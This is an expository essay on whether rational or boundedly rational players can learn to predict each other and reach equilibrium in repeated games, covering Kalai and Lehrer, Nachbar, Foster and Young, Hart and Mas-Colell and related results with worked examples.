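Players don't need absolute continuity if they only want to forecast the next move. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time. One starts by expecting heads about 11 per cent of the time and the other about 89 per cent, and both spread their beliefs smoothly over every possible bias. A smooth spread gives probability zero to any exact figure, including 0.65, so Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't apply. But after 600 flips, the observers' forecasts of the next flip differ by only about one percentage point, and both are close to the truth. Their probabilities for some events in the infinite future still differ by as much as 0.23, down from 0.99 at the start. *Compatible measures and merging* (1996) defines a weaker kind of merging that concerns only the near future and allows lapses as long as they become rare. Equilibrium in a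 repeated game also depends on the more distant future, because a patient player's best choice today depends on what the others will do for a long time.

### From accurate forecasts to equilibrium

Once forecasts are nearly accurate, each player is choosing a best response to nearly correct beliefs about future play. Because payoffs are discounted, small errors in these beliefs change a plan's expected payoff only slightly. So it is natural to conclude that the players are in an ε-equilibrium.

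This reasoning has a gap, because players learn only about what actually happens, and a player who is considering a different action needs to know how the others would react to it. Kalai and Lehrer's own example, which Wyeth and colleagues describe, is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose two shopkeepers on the same street, Rosa and Tom, each decide every day whether to keep prices high (cooperate) or cut them (defect). Each believes that the other will start cutting prices on some unknown date, or perhaps never, but will respond to any price cut by cutting prices forever.

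Suppose Tom and Rosa each give probability 1/2 to the other never cutting prices first, 1/4 to the other planning to cut on the first day, 1/8 on the second, and so on. Each day of high prices rules out one more date, and after ten such days each is 99.9 per cent sure that the other will never cut first. If both are patient, they keep prices high for ever. If Tom had instead been almost sure that Rosa would cut on day 20, he would have cut on day 19, and both would have kept prices low from then on. Both outcomes are equilibria of the repeated game, and the players' initial beliefs determine which one they reach.

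Now suppose that Tom privately hates price wars so much that he would keep his prices high whatever Rosa did. Rosa doesn't know this, and she keeps her own prices high because she fears he would retaliate if she cut them. Since she never cuts them, she never learns that she is wrong. Their actual strategies aren't an equilibrium, because Rosa would gain by undercutting Tom.

Yet they behave each day exactly as they would in an equilibrium in which Tom did threaten to retaliate. Because Rosa behaves well, Tom never has to carry out the threat, so making it is part of a best response even given his tastes. More generally, if we keep the players' actual behaviour but replace each opponent's reaction to a deviation with the reaction that the deviating player expected, nobody wants to deviate and the course of play is unchanged.

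Kalai and Lehrer's conclusion concerns observable play. For any ε > 0, there comes a time after which the probabilities of everything the players will do are within ε of those in some ε-equilibrium of the repeated game. They also assume that a player with several opponents believes that those opponents act independently of one another. Without that assumption, a player might be deterred by the belief that opponents would coordinate in a way that no set of independent strategies could reproduce.

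Rosa's case also shows that the two conditions on beliefs are different. Her beliefs had no grain of truth, because she gave zero probability to Tom's actual strategy. They were still absolutely continuous, because they gave a probability of at least one half to what she observed.

Kalai and Lehrer draw a corollary for players whose uncertainty is modelled as Harsanyi's lottery over types. If these players follow a Bayesian equilibrium of the repeated game, their behaviour will eventually match a Nash equilibrium for the payoffs actually drawn, as if everyone had known those payoffs all along. With finitely many possible types, the grain of truth condition holds automatically, because in a Bayesian equilibrium each player knows every type's strategy and probability, and so gives the opponent's actual strategy positive probability from the start.

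One example is the matching game in which a is either 3 or 1/3, with equal probability, and the players care only about the present. In the first period, B chooses by tossing a fair coin, while A shows Heads if a is 3 and Tails if it is 1/3. B sees A's choice and learns a. From the second period on, both can play the equilibrium for the true value, in which B shows Heads a quarter of the time if a is 3. B's ignorance, which kept the players out of equilibrium in the previous section, lasts only one period here.

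### Which equilibrium patient players reach

This quick result depends on A not caring about the future. Suppose a is 3 and A is patient. If A shows Tails in the first period, B concludes that a is 1/3 and shows Heads three quarters of the time from then on. A can then toss a fair coin every period, just as a player with a = 1/3 would, and get 1.25 on average instead of 0.75. The deception lowers A's payoff by 1 in the first period and raises it by 0.5 in every later one, so A gains overall if A's discount factor is above two thirds. B should foresee this, and then B can no longer infer a from the first move.

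*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (2015) presents a game in which one player's payoff function is drawn at random from two possibilities. It proves that the game has no Bayesian equilibrium in which the players end up repeating the stage-game equilibrium that fits whichever function was drawn. Rational learners who care only about the present converge to stage-game equilibrium, but patient ones need not. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem still holds for patient players, because it concerns equilibrium of the repeated game.

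That is a much weaker prediction, because repeated games have a vast number of equilibria. Game theorists have known this since the 1950s, and they called it the folk theorem because nobody had published it. Young (2007) writes in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning* that "virtually all payoff combinations" are possible in a repeated-game equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what they could secure alone.

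In the matching game with a = 3, A can secure an average of 0.75 and B can secure 0.5, which is also what they earn in the stage-game equilibrium. But they could adopt a five-period cycle in which A always shows Heads while B shows Heads twice and then Tails three times. A would average 1.2 and B 0.6. If either departs from the cycle, both return to the stage-game equilibrium permanently. With a discount factor of 0.95, neither gains by departing, so the cycle is an equilibrium of the repeated game. In this cycle, A shows Heads all the time and B shows Heads 40 per cent of the time, whereas in the stage-game equilibrium they would do so 50 and 25 per cent of the time. Other cycles could give A an average anywhere from just above 0.75 to almost 1.5.

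The folk theorem's prediction is looser in some games than in others. If a is 1, whatever A wins B loses, so the theorem permits only an even split, with each player averaging one half in equilibrium. But players who don't know each other's payoffs don't know whether they are in such a game.

The players also won't necessarily learn each other's preferences. In the stage-game equilibrium of the matching game, A shows Heads half the time whatever a is. B therefore learns nothing about a from watching A play, however long the game lasts, even though B's own equilibrium probability depends on a. Kalai and Lehrer show that the players come to predict each other, which is different from understanding each other's motives. Their result is of little help to an analyst who hopes to infer preferences from a long record of play.

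### Where suitable beliefs could come from

Kalai and Lehrer assume absolute continuity rather than derive it from rationality. In their corollary it follows from Bayesian equilibrium, but this requires players to agree on the odds of each type and know every type's strategy, so the argument assumes equilibrium in a larger game. Players would also trivially satisfy absolute continuity if they were certain, correctly, of each other's strategies. A justification of equilibrium has to start from weaker assumptions. The economist John Nachbar, and later Foster and Young in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, argued that in some games rational players cannot have beliefs that would let them learn to predict each other.

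Since rational players respond optimally to their beliefs, those beliefs must allow for opponents who do the same. The task is therefore to find a set of strategies large enough to be interesting that also contains the best responses of players who believe their opponents' strategies come from that set. Wyeth and colleagues call this the grain of truth problem. Rosa and Tom's strategies meet the second requirement, since the best response to beliefs about when the other will first cut prices is itself a plan for when to first cut prices. But their set is tiny and suits only the prisoner's dilemma. The set of all possible strategies is too large, because there are uncountably many of them and a player cannot give positive probability to each.

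The natural compromise is the set of strategies that a computer program could carry out. But if B's program chooses by simulating A's program, and A's program chooses by simulating B's, neither simulation ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this circularity with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult about what programs, including themselves, are likely to do. For example, a program might ask whether it is more likely to output Heads or Tails and then do the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers at random, half the time each way, and the program outputs Heads half the time.

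If every player can use the oracle, the set includes every computable strategy as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players with such beliefs satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition in any repeated game with computable payoffs. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the present come to show Heads about half the time. They see no advantage in randomising, but they are exactly indifferent between Heads and Tails, so the oracle breaks the tie.

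In the matching game with a = 3, B's ties would have to break in favour of Tails three times out of four. B's own payoffs give no reason for that proportion, so the oracle must provide what the players who reasoned their way to equilibrium got from knowing a. Every player must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see how to justify this assumption for human beings, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

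Other work keeps the grain of truth but relaxes what players must know or do. Wyeth and colleagues prove a result for players who don't know the game, or even that they have opponents. These players use Thompson sampling, which means drawing one hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, acting optimally on it for a while, and then drawing again. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves a similar theorem for agents built on language models, which choose more like samplers than like exact maximisers. Kang's agents can also start out unsure of their own payoffs, whereas Kalai and Lehrer's players must know theirs.

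Kang tested the theory by having copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, play each other in five repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The theory predicts that agents who forecast only the next move will often find a stage-game equilibrium but will generally fail to sustain outcomes that depend on future rewards, while agents who weigh whole plans will sustain them. The simulations matched these predictions. However, Kang's theorem excludes games in which every player does badly once the others can anticipate their move, such as rock-paper-scissors and, for every positive a, the matching game.

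## The view that rational players cannot learn to predict opponents whose payoffs are hidden

Foster and Young argued that when payoffs are hidden, perfectly rational players may never learn to predict each other, whatever they believe at the start and however they learn. Their example is a version of matching pennies, a kind of game that Kang's theorem excludes. If they are right, there are games in which almost no players can satisfy the condition on beliefs that Kalai and Lehrer need.

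### Matching pennies for ice cream

Once a day, A and B each show one side of a penny. If they played for a dollar and both valued money in proportion to the amount, each would know that the equilibrium is to show Heads half the time. Foster and Young replace the dollar with treats. If both show Heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show Tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows Heads and B shows Tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows Tails and B shows Heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Each knows their own tastes, which never change, but not the other's.

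Suppose for now that both players care only about today's round. Over the first ten days B has alternated between Tails and Heads, starting with Tails. A therefore expects Tails on day eleven and shows Tails to win the milk shake. But if B is a good predictor, B foresees this and shows Heads to win the chips, so A's forecast is wrong. One player's forecast will be wrong whenever the forecasts make each player strictly prefer one side. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them intends to randomise and the other predicts this.

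A rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. Suppose the ten days of play lead B to think that A will show Heads with probability 0.127. B is then willing to randomise only if

0.127 u(buy cone) + 0.873 u(eat chips) = 0.127 u(drink coke) + 0.873 u(buy shake),

where u is B's payoff function. The left side is what B expects from Heads and the right side what B expects from Tails. If B liked chips very slightly more, B would show Heads for certain.

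There is no reason why B's tastes should satisfy this equation. B's forecast depends only on B's initial beliefs and the record of play. Ten days of play can go in about a million ways, so B can make at most about a million different forecasts for day eleven, and each gives one equation. If B's payoffs are drawn at random from an interval, the probability that they satisfy any particular equation is zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 0.127. The same holds for all future days together, because the possible records of play are countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. So with probability one, neither A nor B ever randomises, and every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast.

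In the matching game, forecasts stay bad even though only A's payoff is hidden. Suppose chance drew a from an interval and it came out at about 3. Then at least one player's forecast is off by about a quarter or more in every round, however long they play. A shows Heads if A thinks B's chance of Heads is above a quarter, and Tails if A thinks it is below. If A shows Heads, either B thought Heads no more likely than Tails and was wrong by at least a half, or B expected Heads and so shows Tails, which means A was wrong by about a quarter or more. If A shows Tails, one of them is wrong by at least a half.

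Foster and Young credit this kind of argument to the economist James Jordan, who used it in 1993 to show that short-sighted players effectively can't learn a mixed equilibrium, whatever their beliefs.

### The theorem for players who plan ahead

Patient players have more options, such as the five-period cycle described earlier for the matching game, in which nobody randomises, each player can predict the other perfectly, and both earn more than in the stage-game equilibrium. To exclude such arrangements, Foster and Young consider nearly zero-sum games, in which the players have almost nothing to gain by cooperating.

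Their theorem starts from a finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium gives each action positive probability, as in ordinary matching pennies. Before play begins, each payoff changes by a separate random amount, drawn from a continuous distribution on the interval from −λ/2 to λ/2. Each player sees only their own payoffs, but the distribution is common knowledge. They then repeat the game forever with these payoffs. Both maximise exactly, with any discount factors below one, and each forecasts the other's behaviour by any rule based on the actions observed so far. If λ is small enough, then for almost all payoffs that could be drawn, with probability one, at least one player will fail to learn to predict the other and the two won't come close to equilibrium.

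The definitions are lenient, which makes the result stronger. A player learns to predict if the average squared gap between their forecasts and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero, so they can still make bad forecasts if these become rare. Play comes close to equilibrium if the players' probabilities approach, in the same average sense, probabilities that occur at some point in some equilibrium of the repeated game. The theorem also covers players who know exactly how an opponent with each possible payoff function would behave, which is about the most they could know without seeing the payoffs.

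Suppose, for contradiction, that there is a positive probability that both players learn to predict. Then at some point a long stretch of m periods begins in which both forecasts are almost certain to be nearly right. Each player can toss a fair coin in every period, so neither expects to lose more than λ/2 per period. Because the payoffs nearly sum to zero and the forecasts are nearly right, neither can expect to win more than a small multiple of λ. If one player were almost certain to show Heads, the other could foresee this, win the round and toss a fair coin from then on, which would earn more than that small multiple. So both must be randomising, and by the same argument they must keep randomising whatever happens in the next m periods.

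A player who is willing to randomise for m periods in a row must be indifferent between playing Heads throughout and playing Tails throughout, each followed by the best later plan. That later plan also depends on the payoffs, but if m is large, the later periods hardly count, and raising the player's payoffs from Heads by a constant always makes the all-Heads plan relatively better. So with the other payoffs fixed, the two plans are equally good for at most one value of that constant, which has probability zero. Play cannot stay near equilibrium for the same reason. When λ is small, both players use both actions in every period of every equilibrium, so staying near equilibrium would also require these long stretches of randomising.

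Foster and Young add a corollary for every finite game with any number of players. If chance adds independent, normally distributed amounts to the payoffs once before play, there is a positive probability that someone never learns to predict and play never comes close to equilibrium. Normally distributed disturbances can be of any size, so they may bring the payoffs close to those of a game to which the theorem applies. However, that probability may be tiny. If two friends want to meet, and the disturbances are typically a hundredth of what meeting is worth to them, turning their game into matching pennies would take disturbances dozens of times the typical size. Foster and Young do point out that failure is also certain in some games that are not nearly zero-sum. For example, one can start with a nearly zero-sum game and give its players extra actions that are always worse than one of the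 originals, or add players who each have one action that is always best.

### Beliefs that exclude their own best responses

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, had already found a conflict between prediction and rational choice that arises even when the players know all the payoffs. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, simplified and generalized the argument.

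No forecasting rule works against every opponent. Whatever rule A uses, B could always choose the side to which the rule gives the lower probability, and A's forecast would be wrong by at least a half in every period. So a player can learn to predict only opponents whose strategies belong to some limited set, and the question is whether that set can include what a rational opponent would do.

Nachbar's simplest example is a player who is sure that the opponent shows Heads with some fixed probability in every period, but doesn't know the probability. Such a player can learn to predict any opponent of this kind. But the player's best response is to show one side whenever the current estimate is above some threshold and the other side whenever it is below, so the player doesn't show Heads with a fixed probability. If both players reason this way, each is wrong about the other. Richer beliefs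 don't help. If each player believes that the other's strategy depends on only the last ten periods, the best response depends on more than ten.

Nachbar generalises this by asking for sets of strategies that are learnable, consistent and diverse. The sets are learnable if each player learns to predict the other whenever both choose strategies from them, and consistent if each player's set contains a best response to that player's beliefs. Diversity rules out contrived sets. If a set contains a strategy that randomises, it must also contain a related strategy that doesn't, and if one player's set contains a strategy, the other's must contain the same strategy with the actions relabelled. Any standard limit on complexity, such as allowing only strategies with a ten-period memory or only those a computer can carry out, gives sets that are diverse in this sense.

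Nachbar proves that no beliefs meet all three conditions in a large class of games. This holds when neither player has a weakly dominant action (one at least as good as every alternative whatever the opponent does) and the players are impatient enough. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, it holds however patient the players are.

The proof uses what Nachbar calls an evil twin. Suppose a is 3 in the matching game, and A follows a plan that doesn't randomise. B could use the record to work out what A's plan prescribes and show the opposite side. This plan is A's with the labels swapped, so the diversity condition requires A to consider it possible, and learnability requires A to be able to predict it. But if B follows it, A will eventually see that A's own plan loses every round, while showing Heads a quarter of the time would earn at least 3/4. So A's plan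 wasn't a best response. Randomising doesn't help A, because a randomised strategy is optimal only if the plans it randomises over are optimal.

Nachbar (2005), the published version of the general argument, loosely describes the result as neither player anticipating any of the opponent's best responses. Foster and Young found that players whose payoffs vary continuously can't predict each other even with the best possible beliefs. Nachbar argues that any beliefs that do allow prediction must rule out some ordinary strategies in advance, so the players must have completed part of the process of reaching equilibrium before they start.

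Nachbar doesn't claim that learning always fails. In fictitious play, each player predicts the opponent's next move from the opponent's past frequencies. The survey article *Belief Learning* points out that variants of fictitious play converge in many games without meeting the consistency condition. The first part of the theorem doesn't apply to the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is a dominant action, which helps explain why Kalai and Lehrer could use that game as an example.

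### When the possible payoffs form a list

Foster and Young's theorem assumes that payoffs can take any value in an interval. Young acknowledges that its conclusion can fail if the players know that the payoffs belong to a finite or countable set.

The matching game shows why. Suppose both players know that a is equally likely to be any number between 2 and 4. Both are short-sighted and follow the Bayesian equilibrium, so each knows how the other would behave for every value of a. In the first round, B shows Heads with probability 1/4, which would make A indifferent if a were exactly 3. A shows Heads if a is above 3 and Tails if it is below. B considers these equally likely, so B is indifferent and willing to randomise. B then learns from A's choice which half of the interval contains a, and the players do the same with that half.

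If a is 2.7, A's first four moves are Tails, Heads, Tails and Heads. From these, B learns in turn that a is between 2 and 3, 2.5 and 3, 2.5 and 2.75, and 2.625 and 2.75. After ten rounds, B knows a to within 0.002.

If a could take only 1,024 equally likely values, B would know it exactly after ten rounds, and both players could then randomise according to the equilibrium for the true value. But if a can be any number in the interval, each round halves the range of values B considers possible without ever narrowing it to one. B's probability of showing Heads approaches the equilibrium value of 0.27, yet A's next move always depends on a finer detail of a that B hasn't learned. In every round B thinks A is equally likely to show either side, although A has already settled on one, so B's forecast is wrong by a half.

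A list of possible values for a helps B only if the true value is on it. Suppose B has concluded that a is 2.7 when it is really 2.7004. B shows Heads with probability 1/3.7 and still expects A to show Heads half the time. But A, who maximises exactly, shows Heads every time because it earns about a ten-thousandth more per round than Tails. Young considers it realistic to assume that players don't know each other's payoffs, since they can be expected to know at most that those payoffs lie within some range.

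### Equilibrium in the eyes of an observer

In the halving example, B never learns to predict A's moves, but much of the play looks like equilibrium. A's sequence of Heads and Tails amounts to the binary digits of a randomly drawn number, so with probability one A shows each side half the time in the long run. B's frequency approaches 0.27. An observer who knew a, but not how A chose, would have no reason to think that the players were out of equilibrium.

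*Belief Learning* describes a 1991 paper by Jordan as the central work on this kind of convergence. If players who know only their own payoffs learn to predict each other in the survey's sense, an observer who knows their strategies but not their payoffs will come to expect them to play an equilibrium of the actual game. This holds whether the possible payoffs can be listed or form a continuum, but with a continuum the players' actual behaviour need not converge.

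The survey explains the gap with an idea that Harsanyi proposed in 1973 and that Yaw Nyarko and others later emphasised in work on learning. Harsanyi suggested that players in a mixed equilibrium need not randomise, because if each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways that only that player sees, each can have a definite best action while appearing random to the other. Theorists call this purification.

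For example, suppose the matching game is played only once, a is equally likely to be anything from 2.9 to 3.1, and B's payoff from mismatching with Heads is equally likely to be anything from 0.9 to 1.1. In equilibrium, A shows Heads if a is above about 2.998, which has a 51 per cent chance, and B shows Heads if B's payoff from mismatching with Heads is above about 1.05, which has a 25 per cent chance. These are nearly the probabilities of the mixed equilibrium for a = 3, but neither player randomises.

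Whether this answers Foster and Young depends on what counts as predicting an opponent. *Belief Learning* counts a player as successful if their forecasts become as good as those of someone who knows what the opponent would do with each possible payoff function, but not which one the opponent has. B's forecast of an even split is perfect by that standard. Foster and Young instead compare the forecast with what A, knowing a, is about to do, so they count B as always wrong. They agree that average behaviour can look like equilibrium to an observer, but add that the individual players may never use equilibrium strategies.

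The weaker standard is enough for an analyst who wants to know how often each side will come up. It also seems fair to B, since B could not work out the next digit of a from the record. But the players aren't in equilibrium in the sense of Nash's first account, in which players who know the prediction have no reason to deviate. If B knew A's strategy for the actual value of a, B would win every round.

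Like Kalai and Lehrer's corollary, Jordan's result depends on the demanding assumption that players are in a Bayesian equilibrium. Without such assumptions, average play can be misleading. In fictitious play, the long-run frequencies in the matching game approach the equilibrium ones, but *Belief Learning* notes that this can happen while the players go through obvious cycles that a more alert opponent could exploit.

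### Players who only nearly maximise

The impossibility theorem also requires players to maximise exactly. In the example with a = 2.7004, A shows Heads every time to gain a ten-thousandth of a point. A person would hardly notice that difference. If A chose more evenly between two nearly equal options, B's forecast would be nearly right.

Suppose A shows Heads with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d/0.05)),

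where d is how much more A expects from Heads than from Tails. With a = 3 and B showing Heads a quarter of the time, d is zero and A shows Heads half the time. If A overestimates B's probability by 0.001, A's probability of showing Heads only rises to 0.52, whereas an exact maximiser would switch to showing Heads every time. This rule never costs A more than about 0.014 per round in expected payoff.

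Young confirms that the theorem need not hold for players who respond smoothly in this way. *Belief Learning* reports that a nearly maximising version of fictitious play converges to approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game, every game in which the players' interests coincide, and some other classes of games. Young regards exact maximising as an ideal with little or no evidence behind it. Foster and Young later got around their own theorem with a learning rule in which players depart slightly from exact maximising and test hypotheses about their opponent.

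This is a serious weakness if we read the theorem as a prediction about people, but a less serious one if we read it as an answer to Kalai and Lehrer, who wanted to derive equilibrium from full rationality. Nachbar's argument still holds when players only approximately maximise. Such players can reach equilibrium in matching pennies, but they do so with beliefs that exclude their own behaviour.

### Beliefs that allow for rational opponents

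The remaining replies look for beliefs under which rational players do learn. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that Nachbar requires too much, because players only have to be able to predict the play that results when both respond optimally to their beliefs, not every strategy in a broad set.

Suppose two players earn something only if one shows Heads and the other Tails. The evil twin of a player who always shows Heads also always shows Heads, so both earn nothing. No rational opponent who had learned to predict the first player would do this, so the first player's beliefs need not allow for it. Nachbar's argument would need an opponent who does well while hurting the other player, whom Norman calls an evil genius.

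Norman proves that players reach approximate equilibrium if they nearly maximise their payoffs, their sets of strategies contain their own responses, and they learn to predict the play that actually results. In coordination games, these conditions can hold even if each player simply spreads belief evenly over all the strategies with a limited memory, provided that the limit is long enough and both players know it.

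Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors have evil geniuses, because B's best response to a predictable A makes A lose. For such games, Norman proves a new version of the impossibility result that applies if the players are impatient enough. The negative results therefore matter most when the only equilibria are mixed, and much less when players want to coordinate.

Noguchi (2015), in *Bayesian Learning, Smooth Approximate Optimal Behavior, and Convergence to ε‐Nash Equilibrium*, constructs a single set of initial beliefs that leads players to an ε-equilibrium in any finite game with slightly disturbed payoffs, for any discount factor below one. As the title indicates, the players maximise only approximately. Norman explains that Noguchi chooses the beliefs so that each player expects the other to search at random and test hypotheses, which makes it reasonable for both to do so. Norman doesn't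 count this as a counterexample to the difficulties with matching pennies, because it relies on the disturbances to payoffs. The result shows that suitable beliefs exist, but doesn't explain why two strangers would both have them.

The most ambitious attempts try to solve the grain of truth problem, which is to find a broad set of strategies that contains its own best responses. In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) note that small solutions are fragile. If tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent's last move) is added to the strategies that Rosa and Tom consider possible, the set no longer contains its own best responses. Leike and colleagues were the first to find a large set that works, using the reflective oracles that Wyeth and colleagues later used to prove convergence for Bayesian players.

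These constructions don't refute the impossibility results, because each violates an assumption of those results. The set of strategies is learnable and contains its own best responses, so by Nachbar's theorem it can't be diverse in Nachbar's sense when the game is matching pennies. When two moves are equally good, these players choose by consulting the oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues explain that non-random versions of the optimal strategies may not be in the set. A therefore doesn't have to allow for an opponent who can work out A's exact next move and show the opposite side of the coin.

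Foster and Young's theorem doesn't apply because the payoffs in these constructions are computable numbers, which a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. There are only countably many such numbers, because there are only countably many programs, so a number drawn at random from an interval has probability zero of being one of them. The countable exception that Young acknowledged is far more general than a short list, since here it covers every payoff that anyone could write down a procedure to calculate. In practice, a player who rounds payoffs to nearby computable numbers still maximises almost exactly.

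Leike and colleagues also consider players who don't know the game and must learn it by playing. Exact maximising can then prevent learning even if the player's beliefs are suitable. If an action might cause a permanent loss, a cautious player may never try it and so never find out that it is safe. Thompson sampling avoids this because its randomness leads to enough exploration. Wyeth and colleagues show that strategies of this kind reach approximate equilibrium in any computable game. For any ε > 0, the probability that each player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to one, even though the players don't know their own payoffs at the start.

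No computer program can answer every question put to a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate some of these oracles by giving provisional answers and revising them, and that the answers eventually become as accurate as one likes. But the program can't indicate when its answers have reached a given accuracy, so a player who acts on a provisional answer has no guarantee about how accurate it is. The convergence theorems also set no limit on how long the players must wait.

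## The view that hidden payoffs defeat every smooth adjustment rule

Kalai and Lehrer, Nachbar, and Foster and Young asked what players can come to believe about each other. Hart and Mas-Colell made no assumptions about players' beliefs or rationality. They studied rules for adjusting strategies, and called a rule uncoupled if no player's adjustments depend on the other players' payoff functions. They proved that no smooth uncoupled rule leads players to Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with only one equilibrium.

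### Where a player should stop

In their model, time runs continuously and everyone sees everyone else's current mixed strategy, which is more than real players would see. Player i's strategy xᵢ changes at the speed

dxᵢ/dt = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where x lists all the current strategies and uᵢ is player i's own payoff function.

If rules could use everyone's payoffs, players could easily reach equilibrium in games that have only one. Each player would work out their own equilibrium strategy and move steadily towards it. In the matching game with a = 3, B would move its probability of playing Heads towards 1/4, but B can't do this without knowing a.

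Suppose instead that both players drift towards whichever side of the coin currently pays them more. If p is A's probability of Heads and q is B's, a simple version is

dp/dt = q − 1/4 and dq/dt = 1/2 − p.

Neither equation uses the other player's payoffs. But p and q circle the equilibrium forever, because each stops changing only at the instant the other passes through its equilibrium value.

A can fix this by adding a pull towards its own equilibrium probability:

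dp/dt = (q − 1/4) + (1/2 − p).

The circle then becomes an inward spiral, which roughly halves the distance to equilibrium every 1.4 units of time, and B still doesn't need to know a. But A knows to pull towards 1/2 only because A knows B's payoffs. Suppose B's payoffs are private too, and B gets b instead of 1 for showing Tails against A's Heads. A's equilibrium probability is now 1/(1 + b), which is 0.5 if b is 1 and about 0.48 if b is 1.08. A has the same payoffs in both cases, so A must follow the same rule in both. For A to rest at equilibrium whatever b is, the rule must keep A still at 0.5, at 0.48, and at every value in between whenever q is 1/4, so it can't pull A towards any of them.

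### Three players who each want to differ from the next

Hart and Mas-Colell's proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Ann, Ben and Cara sit around a table and each shows Heads or Tails. Ann wants to differ from Ben, Ben from Cara, and Cara from Ann. Each earns 1 for showing Tails when the next person shows Heads, a private amount close to 1 for showing Heads when the next person shows Tails, and nothing for a match. With three players and only two choices, at least one player always matches the next person and would gain by switching, so there is no equilibrium in pure strategies.

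If Ann's private amount is a, she is indifferent between Heads and Tails when Ben shows Heads with probability

a/(1 + a).

So Ann's payoffs determine Ben's equilibrium probability, Ben's payoffs determine Cara's, and Cara's payoffs determine Ann's. If all three amounts are 1, everyone shows Heads half the time.

Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, uncoupled rule leads players to equilibrium in every game of a family if each game has one equilibrium and the family includes every game close enough to a particular game. A rule is smooth if the speeds of adjustment have no jumps or kinks as strategies change. Leading players to equilibrium means that they stay there once they reach it, that every path converges to it, and that nearby paths approach it at an exponential rate.

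Suppose some uncoupled rule did lead the players to equilibrium. If Ann's amount rises to 1.1 and the others stay at 1, Ben's equilibrium probability rises to about 0.524, while Ann's and Cara's remain at 0.5. The rule must then keep Ben at 0.524 when the other two are at 0.5. Ben's own payoffs haven't changed, so his rule hasn't either, and it must also keep him there when everyone's amount is 1. The same argument applies to every probability near one half, so Ben doesn't react when only his own probability differs slightly from one half. The same is true of Ann and Cara.

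To see what happens near equilibrium, we can use the Jacobian matrix, a three-by-three table of how strongly each person's speed responds to a small change in each person's probability. Each person's speed doesn't respond to their own probability, so the diagonal entries are all zero, and so is their sum, called the trace.

The trace is the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, whose real parts are the rates at which different patterns of displacement from the equilibrium grow or decay. It therefore gives the rate at which a tiny cloud of starting points around the equilibrium grows or shrinks in volume. If every nearby path approached the equilibrium at an exponential rate, all the real parts would be negative, and so would the trace. Because the trace is zero, a cloud that contracts in one direction must stretch in another, which contradicts the assumption that the rule worked.

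The outward push appears, for example, when each person raises their probability of Heads at a rate equal to one half minus the next person's probability. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026), in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*, calculate the growth rates for a rule of this kind as −1, 1/2 and 1/2. If all three lean towards Heads equally, the lean dies away, but any differences between them spiral outward and double about every 1.4 units of time. Hart and Mas-Colell show that a smooth uncoupled rule can avoid such growth near this equilibrium only if all three rates are zero, which their condition on exponential approach excludes.

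### How much the theorem requires

The theorem holds however narrow the family of games is. Even if all three people know that the private amounts lie within a thousandth of 1, no smooth uncoupled rule takes them to the exact equilibrium in every case. But this matters little if approximate equilibrium is good enough. If the amounts lie between 0.9 and 1.1 and everyone moves to one half, anyone who then changes strategy can gain at most 0.025. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to approximate equilibrium only if players are much more uncertain about each other's payoffs, and it doesn't settle how close they could come in that case.

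Hart and Mas-Colell's other example helps explain why dropping rationality makes so little difference. Ann and Ben each choose a point on a disc. Near the centre, each wants to be in the same direction from the centre as the other but twice as far out. Near the rim, the ideal point is rotated, so that the only equilibrium is for both to be at the centre. Suppose Ann stays at some point near the centre. As far as Ben knows, that point may be ideal for her whatever he does, in which case the only equilibrium has Ben at his best response to it. A rule that reaches equilibrium in every such game must therefore take Ben to his best response, wherever Ann is. So he has to act as if he were rational, although nobody assumed he was. Ann has to do the same, so each heads for a point twice as far out as the other, and they can't settle at the centre.

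A similar problem arises with market prices. Donald Saari and Carl Simon showed in 1978 that no price adjustment process is certain to reach market equilibrium if it meets natural conditions of the same kind, such as the requirement that each price not respond to conditions in other markets.

### Fictitious play and Shapley's cycle

Before 2003, theorists had shown that many particular rules fail. The oldest is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player plays a best response to how often the opponent has chosen each action in the past. Players need to know only their own payoffs to do this, so the rule is uncoupled.

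In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published the classic example of its failure, a variant of rock-paper-scissors. Row's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Middle | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Bottom | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both players choose each option a third of the time and each expects to earn 1. Suppose they start with Top and Centre, and stay with their current move whenever two moves look equally good. Column switches to Right, the best response to Top. Once Column has played Right often enough, Row switches to Middle. Column then moves to Left, Row to Bottom, Column to Centre, and Row back to Top.

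Each combination lasts longer than the one before, because a player needs more new evidence to outweigh a longer record. The first six last 1, 3, 9, 24, 63 and 162 rounds, and later ones keep growing by a factor of about two and a half. So neither the frequencies nor the forecasts ever settle. Because the players never land on the zeros, together they earn 3 per round, more than the 2 they would expect in equilibrium.

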